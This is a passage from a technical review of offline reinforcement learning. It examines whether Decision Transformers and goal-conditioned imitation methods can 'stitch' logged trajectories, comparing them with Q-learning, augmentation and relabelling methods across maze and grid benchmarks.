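Yamagata and colleagues attribute the Decision Transformer's weak results here to a lack of stitching. Yet in the medium and large mazes with dense rewards, it scored about three times as high as the best logged trajectory. Its lead in the umaze with sparse rewards is smaller than the spread between training runs. The scores in the larger mazes do not fit the simple account that the policy can only replay logged trajectories.

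They may not show stitching either. The best 5% of logged episodes in the large maze lasted about 315 steps on average. If the test episodes ran longer than that, an agent could earn a higher return just by reaching the goal area and staying there. The dense reward also gives each trajectory a more informative label.

A small grid world with 36 cells and eight directions of movement gives cleaner evidence. Each move loses 10 points and reaching the goal earns 100, so the shortest route, which takes five moves, earns 50. Yamagata and colleagues collected episodes with a uniformly random policy and left out one with a positive return. The best of the 100 episodes they kept earned −10, equivalent to reaching the goal in 11 moves, and the average was −415.5. They also varied the direction assigned to each action number from cell to cell, so the network couldn't solve the task by learning to repeat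 one action everywhere.

Given a target return of 50, the ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 15.9 over ten training runs, well short of CQL's 40.0. Yamagata and colleagues describe this as a bad failure, but all ten runs beat the best logged episode. Copying the common behaviour in the data can't explain that, since the logged agent moved at random and scored very poorly.

The 15.9 comes from the best point in each training run, which can only be found by running test episodes in the environment. By the end of training, the average had fallen to −18.1, while CQL ended at 38.0. Only three of the ten Decision Transformer runs still beat −10. Further training on the same labels mostly destroyed whatever the model had learned about combining moves.

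Replay also remains possible in a limited form. Suppose a random walk wandered for 30 moves, returned to the start and then reached the goal in seven more. Its episode return would be −270, but its return-to-go on the second visit to the start would be 30. Deleting episodes by their total return leaves such segments in the data. The Decision Transformer in this experiment received only the last two steps as input, so it could copy the segment without the wandering before it. It could also cut a loop out of a single walk by copying the later of two visits to the same cell, where the return-to-go is higher. That would join two parts of one trajectory, which is easier than joining parts of different ones.

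The grid and the graph both used random walkers, and in both the Decision Transformer found routes better than most of those in its training data. On stitch-easy, where the direction of movement depended on the starting point, it failed with every target. The history problem predicts this contrast, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute it to history alone.

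## Does conditioning on goals instead of returns avoid the problem?

Goal-conditioned policies also struggled to stitch when researchers removed complete routes from the AntMaze logs. RvS had done far better on AntMaze with the goal's location as input than with a target return, which suggested that a more informative label might make dynamic programming unnecessary, but it was trained on logs that still contained those routes.

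Goal-conditioned supervised learning labels each logged step with a state that the same trajectory reached later. A step can have many such labels, but they all come from its own trajectory.

### Two crossing paths

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, show the consequence with five states and two actions, up and right. One logged policy starts at state 2 and moves up through state 3 to state 5. Another starts at state 1 and moves right through state 3 to state 4. The layout is the same as in the park example, and it gives the following training data:

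| State | Action | Goals paired with this step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up | 3, 5 |
| 1 | right | 3, 4 |
| 3 | up | 5 |
| 3 | right | 4 |

Suppose the user asks an agent in state 2 to reach state 4. A Markovian policy would choose "right" at state 3, because goal 4 always goes with "right" there. But no training example pairs state 2 with goal 4, so the ratio of counts at state 2 is 0/0. The good first step lacks the label it needs, whereas in the return-conditioned example it had a misleading one. Q-learning would pass the reward for reaching state 4 back to state 3 and then to state 2.

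A user who knew the map could ask for state 3 first and then for state 4, since the data cover both requests. The policy has no way to find that intermediate goal itself.

### Stitching as generalisation to new pairs

Ghugare and colleagues turn this into a general definition. They assume that several policies $\beta_h$ produced the logs, where $h$ is a context that the logs do not record, such as the destination or the person in control. Averaging these policies in each state gives a single Markovian policy:

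$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s)$$

Here $p(h \mid s)$ is the probability that an agent found in state $s$ was following context $h$. Plain behaviour cloning on all the logs learns this averaged policy. By a known result, it visits each state as often overall as the separate policies do. To describe where a policy $\pi$ goes from a particular state, they use the discounted distribution of future states:

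$$p_+^{\pi}(g \mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, p_t^{\pi}(g \mid s)$$

where $p_t^{\pi}(g \mid s)$ is the probability of being in $g$ exactly $t$ steps after $s$. If $f(s,g)$ is the trained policy's success rate at reaching $g$ from $s$, its "combinatorial generalisation" is the difference

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_+^{\beta},\; g \sim p_+^{\beta}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{test performance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h,\; s \sim p_+^{\beta_h},\; g \sim p_+^{\beta_h}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]}_{\text{training performance}}$$

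In training, one context determines both the state and the goal. At test time, the goal can be any state the averaged policy might reach, including states it could reach only by switching contexts.

The two distributions differ in the five-state example. No logged policy goes from state 2 to state 4, so that pair has probability zero in training, however many trajectories the policies produce. The averaged policy picks up or right with equal probability at state 3. From state 2, it therefore reaches state 4 after two steps half the time and stays there, which gives

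$$p_+^{\beta}(4 \mid 2) = (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{2} + \frac{\gamma^3}{2} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\gamma^2}{2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.4.

More data or a larger network can reduce the error on new examples from the training distribution, but the usual guarantees for supervised learning don't extend to state-goal pairs that this distribution never produces. A network won't necessarily fail on those pairs, and Ghugare and colleagues test whether it does.

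The definition also helps explain why random walkers are an easy case. With only one context, the averaged policy is the logged policy, so the two distributions are identical if the trajectories are long enough. They differ when the logs contain only short trajectories, as in *OGBench*'s stitch data.

The definition has a weakness, because a policy that never reaches any goal has a gap of zero. The test distribution also includes many pairs that occur in training, which dilutes failures on the new ones. The maze experiments avoid this dilution by testing only on new pairs.

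Ghugare and colleagues also define stitching more narrowly than is common. They distinguish three abilities that researchers call stitching: finding a good path that is rare in the logs, repeatedly improving a policy, and connecting states that never occur in the same trajectory. Their definition covers only the third.

### Success by ignoring an input

Networks sometimes connect such states. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers on a small five-state problem with two logged policies, and three of the ten completed the route missing from the logs. Those three had learned to go up in the starting state regardless of the goal. The other seven had learned to go right whenever the goal was state 4, regardless of the current state, so they took the wrong first step.

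Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but only one happens to work on the new pair. When Ghugare and colleagues made the logged policies vary their first action, so that the right choice depended on the goal, none of ten runs succeeded. On a seven-state version, the same change reduced successes from ten out of ten to zero.

The same pattern appeared on stitch-easy and stitch-hard, where RvS succeeded only when the usual first action was also correct. But the three successful Decision Transformers also took a second step that no logged trajectory with the same history contained, so a goal can sometimes override the history, at least in a problem this small.

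### Mazes without the shortcuts

D4RL's maze data allow similar shortcuts. In the top row of the umaze, for example, the logged agent always moves right, so a policy can choose its direction there without using the goal. Ghugare and colleagues also found that most of the test pairs occur in the training distribution.

They therefore collected new data in the same three mazes, for both the ball and the four-legged robot. Each logged policy stays in its own region, and the regions overlap only slightly. Starts and goals within a region are random, so the agent passes through the same corridor in both directions. Each test uses two to six start-goal pairs, with the start and goal of each pair in different regions.

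The Decision Transformer (with a goal in place of the return and a context length of 5) and RvS both performed poorly on these pairs, though their success rates were sometimes above zero. Ghugare and colleagues suspect that the successes came from shortcuts like the ones above. Increasing the data tenfold, to 10 million transitions, barely improved the Decision Transformer's average over the ball mazes. Adding layers had no effect.

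Ghugare and colleagues report the success rates as bar charts, but later tests on *OGBench*'s stitch data give exact figures for plain goal-conditioned cloning. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, list these success rates in percent:

| Robot and maze | Goal-conditioned cloning | Goal-conditioned IQL |
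|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 45 | 29 |
| Ant, large | 3 | 7 |
| Humanoid, medium | 29 | 12 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 0 |

Cloning does much worse in the large mazes, where a route must combine more pieces. But IQL, which uses dynamic programming, beats cloning in only one of the four. Being able to stitch in principle is evidently not enough when the robot is hard to control and the value estimates are poor. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) studies what stitching requires when an agent can also collect new data.

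### Swapping goals where trajectories meet

If the missing pairs are the problem, one remedy is to add them to the training data. Ghugare and colleagues do this with "temporal data augmentation":

1. Before training, sort all logged states into groups of similar states with a standard clustering algorithm. They used 20 groups for the umaze, 40 for the medium maze and 80 for the large one.
2. Draw an ordinary training example, consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and a goal $g$ from later in the same trajectory.
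3. With probability one half, pick a random state $w$ from the same group as $g$. This state may belong to a different trajectory.
4. Pick a random later state from $w$'s trajectory and use it as the new goal.
5. Train the policy to take $a$ in $s$ when given this new goal.

In the five-state example, the ordinary training data includes "at 2, with goal 3, go up". The other path also passes through state 3 and then reaches state 4. Replacing goal 3 with goal 4 gives the missing entry, "at 2, with goal 4, go up". Going up is still sensible because it leads to state 3, where the paths meet.

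The augmentation adds about five lines of code and needs no value estimates. It improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer on five of the six maze tasks. With images as input, it improved RvS on all four tasks and the Decision Transformer on three. One of these image tasks used returns instead of goals. In its data, two logged policies each collected a different key for 1 point, and the user asked for a return of 2. The largest improvement across all ten tasks was 2.5-fold.

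The swap does not fully solve the history problem. It relabels steps before the meeting point, so the training data contains no example of an agent that came from state 2 turning right at state 3. A Decision Transformer still has to make that turn after an unfamiliar history. The short context of five steps may have helped, since the agent's earlier states in a maze soon drop out of it.

One swap also covers only one change of trajectory. Ghugare and colleagues prove that the new goals approximately follow the distribution of an agent that switches context once. Their proof assumes that nearby states are about equally reachable, meaning that the probabilities of two states a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $L d$ under any logged policy, for some constant $L$. The approximation error grows with $L$ and with the largest distance between states in the same group.

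This assumption is the method's weak point. Two points on either side of a thin wall have similar coordinates, but the path between them may be long. If the method groups them together, the swap can teach the agent to head for the wall. For the four-legged robot, the state also includes joint positions and velocities, so the distance depends partly on posture. Grouping states by their $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone improved performance further, but this required knowing which parts of the state matter. Simple pixel distance worked surprisingly well for images, though Ghugare and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed.

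*MGDA* (2024) tries to choose better goals with a learned model of the environment, but on some datasets it did not consistently beat earlier augmentation methods.

Lawson and colleagues change how the network encodes goals instead of using explicit swaps. If the encoding of goal 4 resembles that of goal 3, the policy responds to a request for state 4 as it would to a request for state 3, which it has learned to carry out. Their method, BYOL-γ, trains the encoder to predict the encodings of later states in the same trajectory. It raised the average success rate of cloning from 26% to 35% across eight *OGBench* tasks, and from 3% to 19% in the large ant maze. It still never reached the distant goals in the giant maze.

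### Asking for the highest chance of success

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, object that swapped goals may be unreachable. The objection applies most clearly to an earlier method by Yang and colleagues that picks the new goal at random from another trajectory. In two image-based mazes, Lei and colleagues found that a Decision Transformer trained with these random swaps did worse than one trained without them. In the medium ball maze, they also found that policies trained with Ghugare and colleagues' more careful swaps often headed through walls.

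Their own method, GCReinSL, gives the policy a third input, the probability of reaching the goal. It works in three stages:

1. A generative model learns to estimate how likely the logged agents were to reach goal $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With a suitable reward, this probability is the Q-function of the behaviour policy.
2. The policy learns to predict the logged action from the state, the goal and this estimate. At the same time, a second output learns the highest estimate among the logged actions, using the same kind of lopsided squared error as IQL.
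3. At test time, the program predicts the highest probability for the current state and goal, and the policy outputs the action that goes with it.

The method never updates an estimate from the estimate at the next state, so it avoids the unstable part of Q-learning. Lei and colleagues claim that it can still stitch. Their illustration is nearly the same as the five-state example. At the start, the action that leads to the crossing reaches the goal with probability 1/2, and the alternative reaches it with probability 0. A policy conditioned on the higher probability therefore takes the right first step.

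But if the method's estimator fitted the data exactly, it would give 0 for both actions, not 1/2. It trains on goals from later in the same trajectory, and no logged trajectory from that start reaches the goal. The 1/2 is correct for the averaged policy, which chooses its direction afresh at the crossing. Lawson and colleagues make the general point that learning from whole logged trajectories captures a mixture of the separate policies' futures, not the future of the averaged policy. Lei and colleagues checked their estimator's accuracy in a small grid, but with data from a single policy, where the mixture and the averaged policy's future are the same.

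Any stitching must therefore come from the networks generalizing across nearby states and goals, or from something else in the training. Lei and colleagues also set GCReinSL's augmentation probability to 0.5, the same as for the swapping methods, so it may have trained on some swapped goals too. If so, its gains can't be attributed to the extra input alone.

On Ghugare and colleagues' maze data, GCReinSL improved both the Decision Transformer and RvS. Lei and colleagues estimate a 77.5% chance that GCReinSL beats the cluster-based swaps on a randomly chosen ball maze, and a 62% chance on a randomly chosen ant maze. Most success rates in the large ant maze were close to zero, so ranking the methods there means little.

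On AntMaze, Lei and colleagues also tested a version for ordinary rewards that replaces the return-to-go with an estimated Q-value. It averaged 42.3 on the four larger tasks, compared with 0.3 for the Decision Transformer and 67.1 for IQL. They consider this evidence of stitching because they believe the logs contain no complete routes. But cloning only the successful runs averaged 35.4 on these tasks, so most of the improvement could come from using the logged successes better. The scores are also the best reached during training.

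### Generating goals by dynamic programming

A direct comparison of ways to choose new goals suggests that a method must combine information across trajectories at some point. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model that takes a state and an action and outputs a possible future state. Half of the policy's training goals come from this model. The paper's method, TD-Aug, trains the model partly on states from later in the same trajectory and partly on the model's own predictions from those states. Training on these predictions is dynamic programming applied to future states instead of values, and it lets the model predict states beyond the end of a logged trajectory.

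They tested it on *OGBench*'s ball mazes, after collecting the stitch data again so that each run ends when the agent reaches its goal. The table gives success rates in percent. In the teleport maze, some locations send the agent to a random exit.

| Source of the extra goals | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 26 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| Model trained on logged futures only | 70 | 28 | 0 | 48 | 37 |
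| Model that predicts one step at a time | 94 | 51 | 0 | 40 | 46 |
| Model trained by dynamic programming from the next state only | 96 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| TD-Aug | 99 | 97 | 54 | 66 | 79 |

The cluster-based swaps averaged 50 points. A model trained only on logged futures scored 6 points higher than plain cloning, so extra goals help little if single trajectories already reach them. TD-Aug was the only augmentation in the table that succeeded in the giant maze. Dynamic programming from the next state alone did no better than clustering, and TD-Aug did better because it combined dynamic programming with logged futures. TD-Aug also used a longer prediction horizon than the other two trained models, which got worse at longer horizons.

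When the model continues from a logged state, it uses the action that the same trajectory took there, so two trajectories must share a similar state and a similar action before the model can cross from one to the other. In the five-state example, the paths share only a state, so an exact model would never generate state 4 from state 2. Crossing is easier in corridors, because many runs pass through them in the same direction.

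TD-Aug also helped outside the ball mazes. In two image-based ant mazes, it raised average success from 29% to 56%, although a simpler cloning network without augmentation reached 45%. For three manipulation tasks, Lawson and colleagues built logs in which each trajectory contains a single action, such as moving one block or pressing one button. Cloning averaged 13% on the full multi-step tasks, and TD-Aug raised this to 52%.

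The policy in TD-Aug still learns by predicting logged actions, but its goal labels contain value information. Lawson and colleagues prove that if all the goals come from an exact model, training is equivalent to one round of policy improvement that weights each logged action by the averaged policy's Q-value for the goal. As in the 15-by-15 grid, one round may not be enough when the logged agents usually moved away from the goal.

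## Would larger networks or other architectures close the gap?

TD-Aug did best in the ball mazes because it used dynamic programming to generate goals, but a network that generalises well enough might connect trajectories without it. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (October 2025) reports that a larger network improved stitching more than dynamic programming did. However, its agents acted on learned values and collected their own data, so the result may not apply to an offline policy that imitates logged actions.

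### Two ways to learn a value

The paper compares two ways to train a critic, meaning a network that estimates Q-values. Monte Carlo learning moves each estimate toward the discounted return that the agent actually collected:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves it toward the next reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state:

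$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

Here $a'$ can be the best next action, as in Q-learning, or an action drawn from the current policy. TD learning is a form of dynamic programming that uses sampled transitions.

In the park example, Monte Carlo learning gives the step from gate A to the fountain a value of 0 because that walk ended at the locked gate. Q-learning gives the same step a value of 1. The return-to-go in RCSL is also a Monte Carlo outcome, usually undiscounted. The usual view is therefore that neither Monte Carlo critics nor RCSL policies can stitch.

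### Trajectories that never quite meet

The trajectories in the park example meet exactly at the fountain, but continuous trajectories almost never meet at exactly the same point. The paper compares the path of an ant on a sheet of paper, which often crosses itself, with the path of a fly in a room, which rarely does.

A robot's state has many more dimensions. The AntMaze robot has two position coordinates and eight joint angles, and dividing each into ten intervals gives ten billion cells. A million logged steps could visit at most one cell in ten thousand, even ignoring velocities. A walking robot uses only a small fraction of these postures, so real logs overlap more than this suggests. *BATS* (2022), a method that plans over logged states, has the same difficulty. The logs alone offer little or no choice of action at each state, so the method has to add links between states before planning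 is useful.

If no states are shared, TD learning loses its advantage. Suppose that a table has an entry for each logged state and action, and that every state occurs only once. The only logged action at $s_{t+1}$ is then $a_{t+1}$, so repeated updates give

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 Q(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) = \cdots = G_t$$

This is exactly the Monte Carlo estimate. TD learning can differ from it only if the critic's estimate at $s_{t+1}$ also reflects nearby states from other trajectories. Every method therefore relies on the network to treat nearby states alike, which carries the same risk at walls as the cluster-based swaps. A network that generalises better could help with either Monte Carlo or TD targets.

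### Carrying boxes across a grid

To test this, the paper uses a grid on which an agent picks up boxes and has to put them all on target squares. The agent receives the current arrangement and the desired one. Because the states are discrete, the researchers can tell exactly which ones the agent has visited. There are two main tests:

- In "Quarters", the training tasks move all the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter. The test task moves them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which two training tasks in a row would achieve.
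- In "Few-to-Many", some boxes already stand on their targets in training. In the test none do, so the agent has to move more boxes than any training task required.

The paper measures stitching by the generalisation gap, the success rate on the training task minus the success rate on the test task.

On Quarters, with a 6-by-6 grid and a single box, DQN (deep Q-network), a TD method, succeeded almost every time in both training and testing. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive RL and C-learning, had large gaps between training and test success even in this easiest case. With more boxes, only DQN kept any meaningful test success, and it fell to 0% with four. In some failures, the agent carried a box toward the diagonal quarter too early, which produced an arrangement it had never seen in training. TD learning passes values between familiar states, but it gives no guarantee about new ones.

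Few-to-Many avoids this problem because every arrangement of boxes that can occur in the test also occurs in training, and only the pairing of arrangement and goal is new. On a 5-by-5 grid, the researchers trained agents to move two boxes while a third started on its target, then tested them on moving all three. DQN had almost no gap. The gaps were fairly small for contrastive RL and for both the Monte Carlo and TD versions of C-learning. A Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, which the paper attributes mostly to poor exploration.

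The researchers then enlarged the critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024, which gave it roughly a hundred times as many weights. Test success rose and the gap tended to shrink for both Monte Carlo and TD methods. Contrastive RL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD C-learning gained the most. The paper concludes that the difference between TD and Monte Carlo learning is "significantly smaller" than the difference between small and large networks. It shows these results in charts and doesn't report a number for either difference.

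This ranking depends heavily on the choice of task. The comparison of network sizes used only Few-to-Many, where most Monte Carlo methods already did nearly as well as TD methods. TD learning had a large advantage on Quarters with one box, but the paper does not report results for the larger critic on that task, so whether a larger network would also close that gap is unknown.

Few-to-Many is also a fairly mild test of stitching. Once the agent has put the first box on a target, it faces the same kind of task it trained on. Before that, it only has to act sensibly, which a network could do by treating the unfamiliar goal like a familiar one. The agents may also have seen some of the missing pairs, because these methods learn from states the agent reached later in an episode, whether or not they were the assigned goal. An exploring agent that happened to move all three boxes would have produced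 such a pair.

Besides being larger, the critic used residual connections, a different activation function and a different placement of normalisation. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) notes that enlarging a value network alone often worsens performance or makes training diverge, and that normalisation and classification losses can reduce the problem. Advice to use a larger critic is therefore incomplete, even for the methods that the October 2025 paper tested.

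### From critics to imitation

A Monte Carlo critic has the same label problem as an RCSL policy but uses its estimates differently. On the three-state logs from earlier, an exact Monte Carlo critic would give both actions at $s_0$ a value of 0, because no episode from there earned a reward. At $s_2$ it would give $a_1$ a value of 1 and $a_0$ a value of 0. An agent that picks the highest-valued action would choose at random at $s_0$ and, if it reached $s_2$, take $a_1$. It would succeed half the time, as the Markovian RCSL policy did when the user raised the target by hand. The agent needs no manual adjustment because it compares the actions afresh in each state, whereas the RCSL policy carries its target forward from the start.

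This is an advantage for the critic, but it doesn't fix the first step. A larger network that fitted the logged returns exactly wouldn't fix it either. Any benefit from size has to come from how the network generalises between similar states or goals.

The agents in the October 2025 paper also had much better labels than an offline policy usually gets. They collected 500 million transitions as they learned, so the returns increasingly came from agents that were competent at the training tasks. Labels in an offline dataset don't improve this way. The paper didn't test a separate policy network, and lists this as a limitation.

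The most direct evidence on imitation is less encouraging. Ghugare and colleagues found that adding layers did not improve the goal-conditioned Decision Transformer's performance on state-goal pairs missing from their maze data. They tested a modest range of sizes, so this does not rule out an effect at a much larger scale.

### What the scaling studies measured

Larger return-conditioned policies do better on measures other than stitching. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes the 2022 Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single model that came close to human performance across 46 Atari games and improved predictably with size. But the survey calls it essentially an imitation learning method, and a model can achieve a high average Atari score by selecting good trajectories without stitching them.

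*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) tested sequence models with 32 million to 736 million parameters, trained on offline data from many tasks. It counted the training environments in which a model reached at least 80% of a reference score. Results improved substantially up to 308 million parameters and then levelled off, although the largest model trained with a smaller batch because of memory limits. Performance on training environments shows how well a larger model learns from varied data, but not whether it can complete a route that is missing from the data.

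Network size matters less on the usual robot tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most D4RL locomotion datasets while using a small fraction of the parameters.

### Replacing the attention layers

Several groups have changed the Decision Transformer's architecture while keeping it roughly the same size. In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) began with the attention layers, which compute how much weight to give each earlier token. In a model trained on Hopper data, the weights were spread over all 20 steps of the context. When they had the model learn a single fixed set of weights instead, nearly all the weight went to recent steps and the score improved.

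They therefore replaced attention with convolution filters that each cover six tokens, or two time steps. This could reduce the history problem, because three such layers can reach back only about five steps. But five steps might be enough to identify the kind of trajectory, as 20 apparently were on stitch-easy.

The ConvFormer also relied more on the target return than the Decision Transformer did. On one Hopper dataset, replacing the return inputs with zeros barely hurt the Decision Transformer but lowered the ConvFormer's score by more than 40%. This sensitivity should help when the return labels are good, but it can't correct bad ones.

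Kim and colleagues did not run a dedicated stitching test. They reported that the ConvFormer averaged 82.2 on locomotion, compared with 76.4 for the Decision Transformer, and 86.2 on Atari, compared with 62.2. A hybrid that kept attention in the last layer reached 94.7 on Atari. They used only the two umaze datasets from AntMaze, which are the easiest. The ConvFormer averaged 81.8 there and the Decision Transformer 65.8, but this 16-point lead fell to about 5 points when both models used the Decision Transformer's original activation function.

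*Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2024) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a compact hidden state. This version, DeMa, averaged 111.8 on Atari, compared with 62.2 for the Decision Transformer. Three quarters of that gain came from Assault and Gopher, two games in which DeMa received a higher target return than the Decision Transformer. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the architecture with that of the target.

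Dai and colleagues also tested on Maze2D, where the Decision Transformer is weak, so their results give some indication of whether a new architecture helps there. The table adds the best logged scores and the CQL scores from Yamagata and colleagues.

| Maze2D task | Best logged score | Decision Transformer | ConvFormer | DeMa | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 21.1 | 31.0 | 36.3 | 54.3 | 94.7 |
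| medium | 12.8 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 10.3 | 41.8 |
| large | 16.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 49.6 |

DeMa did much better in the umaze, but in the larger mazes all three sequence models scored below the best logged trajectory and far below CQL. Nobody removed complete solutions from these data, so the low scores do not measure stitching alone. Still, replacing attention in two quite different ways left the weakness in larger mazes almost unchanged.

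### Moving the return, and adding memory

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes removing the return-to-go from the transformer's input sequence. It argues that a single number should not get as much computation as a full state or action. Its model, SlimDT, combines the return with the state either before or after the transformer processes the sequence. The transformer therefore reads two tokens per step instead of three, which cuts the theoretical computation for attention to 4/9 of the original.

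SlimDT averaged 82.6 on locomotion tasks, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. On robot-hand tasks, the Decision Transformer averaged 32.2, while SlimDT averaged 48.3 with its best single design and 53.1 with the best of several designs for each dataset. Wang and colleagues ran no maze or stitching test. SlimDT still trains on the logged return and a history of 20 steps, so there is little reason to expect it to solve either the label problem or the history problem.

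Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, instead gave the Decision Transformer a longer memory by adding layers whose weights change during an episode. The model could use information from 20 times further back than its context window. In their test, X-Maze, the agent receives a series of instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order, with no navigation involved. A perfect hand-written policy produced all 10,000 training trajectories, so there was nothing to stitch. Longer memory helps when the state leaves out something important, but it could make the history problem worse.

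One comparison by Dai and colleagues suggests that learned values matter more than architecture, at least for average scores. Replacing the transformer with Mamba raised the average score over six locomotion datasets from 63.4 to 66.0. Adding Q-values to the training raised it to 81.0 with a transformer and 79.7 with Mamba. The Mamba version with Q-values had about 500,000 parameters, fewer than the original Decision Transformer, so its gain did not come from a larger network.

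## Can dynamic programming repair the return labels?

Dynamic programming can correct the return labels where its value estimates are accurate, but correct labels do not solve the history problem. The best-known method of this kind is the Q-learning Decision Transformer, which Yamagata and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their deletion tests. It uses Q-learning to estimate what return was possible after each logged step, then raises the labels that are too low. Later methods instead put the learned values into the policy's training loss, which can also change what the policy does after an unhelpful history. Two of these methods have scored far higher than the Decision Transformer in the larger AntMaze mazes.

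### Relabelling each trajectory from its end

The method has three steps:

1. Train a value function on the logs with conservative Q-learning (CQL).
2. Go backwards through each logged trajectory and raise the labels that fall short of the value estimates.
3. Train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels.

CQL finds its Q-function by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \hat{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

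where $D$ is the logged data, $\mu$ the policy being learned and $\hat{Q}$ the estimate from the previous round. The second term is the usual Q-learning error. The first term lowers the values of actions the policy prefers and raises the values of logged actions, so that actions nobody tried don't end up looking best. If the conservative weight $\alpha$ is large enough, the state value $V(s)$, which averages the Q-values over the learned policy's actions, is a lower bound on the true value.

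To relabel a trajectory, the program sets the label after the last step to 0 and works backwards:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\, V(s_t)\big)$$

Each label is the step's reward plus either the label of the next step or the estimated value of the next state, whichever is larger. Expanding the rule, with $V = 0$ at the end of the trajectory, gives

$$R_t = \max_{u > t}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{u-1} r_k + V(s_u)\right]$$

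So the label is the best total available from following the logged trajectory to some later state and then switching to the learned policy.

In Yamagata and colleagues' small example, the good first move had the label −11 because that trajectory went on to the fail state. The next state has a value of −1, since the goal is one step away, so the new label is −1 + max(−10, −1) = −2, which is the target a user would ask for. The move into the fail state keeps its label of −10 because the rule uses the value of the state a step leads to, and no better return is available from the fail state.

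Yamagata and colleagues justify taking the maximum of the logged return and CQL's value estimate by the fact that the estimate is a lower bound. If a lower bound exceeds the logged return, it must be closer to the best achievable return. Otherwise, they keep the logged return because the trajectory achieved it. This assumes that the return wasn't due to luck. In a random environment, a lucky return can also exceed the estimate, and the label then stays too high because the rule can only raise labels.

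Each return-to-go normally equals the step's reward plus the next return-to-go, but raising a label breaks this relation. The countdown used at test time always satisfies it, and a second pass restores it in the training data. For each context window, this pass keeps the last label and recomputes the earlier ones from the rewards, using $\hat{R}_{t'} = r_{t'} + \hat{R}_{t'+1}$. In the 6-by-6 grid, leaving out the second pass lowered the average score from 42.2 to 29.7, though scores varied a lot between runs. Leaving it out made no clear difference on three robot datasets and one maze.

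### The three-state example with new labels

Yamagata and colleagues did not apply their rule to the three-state example, but the calculation is short. Suppose Q-learning has found the correct value of 1 for $s_2$. The labels then change as follows:

| Logged step | Episodes | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, take $a_0$, episode ends | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_0$, take $a_1$, reach $s_2$ | 50 | 0 | 1 |
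| $s_2$, take $a_0$ (having started at $s_0$) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$, take $a_1$, reach $s_2$ | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| $s_2$, take $a_1$ (having started at $s_1$) | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Only the label that misled the Markovian policy changes. With a target of 1 and the ordinary countdown, the policy now takes $a_1$ at $s_0$, receives no reward, keeps its target of 1 and takes $a_1$ again at $s_2$. It earns the reward every time.

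A Decision Transformer with a context of two steps also gets the first action right. At $s_2$, its input is "target 1 at $s_0$, took $a_1$, target 1 at $s_2$", which never occurs in the training data. The logs contain 50 windows with the same states and actions, but with a target of 0 at both steps and followed by $a_0$. Relabelling does not change these windows, because the label of the last step was already correct and the second pass recomputes the earlier label from it.

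The other similar training input is "target 1 at $s_1$, took $a_1$, target 1 at $s_2$", followed by $a_1$. The network will output the correct action if it generalises from the targets and the wrong one if it generalises from the starting state. Both rules fit the relabelled data perfectly, so the new labels do not favour the correct rule.

The goal swaps by Ghugare and colleagues leave the same gap, but a value can include any number of changes of trajectory, unlike a single swap.

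In the related-work discussion of *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang and colleagues list Q-learning relabelling among the methods that overcome the stitching difficulty of return-conditioned models. In the three-state example, relabelling overcomes this difficulty only for a policy without memory.

### Results in the grid and in Maze2D

The 6-by-6 grid, where the best possible return is 50, is nearly a test of the labels alone because its random walks largely avoid the history problem.

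| Average return over ten runs | CQL | Decision Transformer | Relabelled Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best point in training | 40.0 | 15.9 | 42.2 |
| End of training | 38.0 | −18.1 | 31.1 |

Yamagata and colleagues report the first row as their main result, in which the relabelled policy slightly beats the method that supplied its values. The second row better shows what an offline user would get. There, the relabelled policy falls behind CQL by the end of training, but all ten of its runs finish with a positive return, so the labels were clearly most of the problem here.

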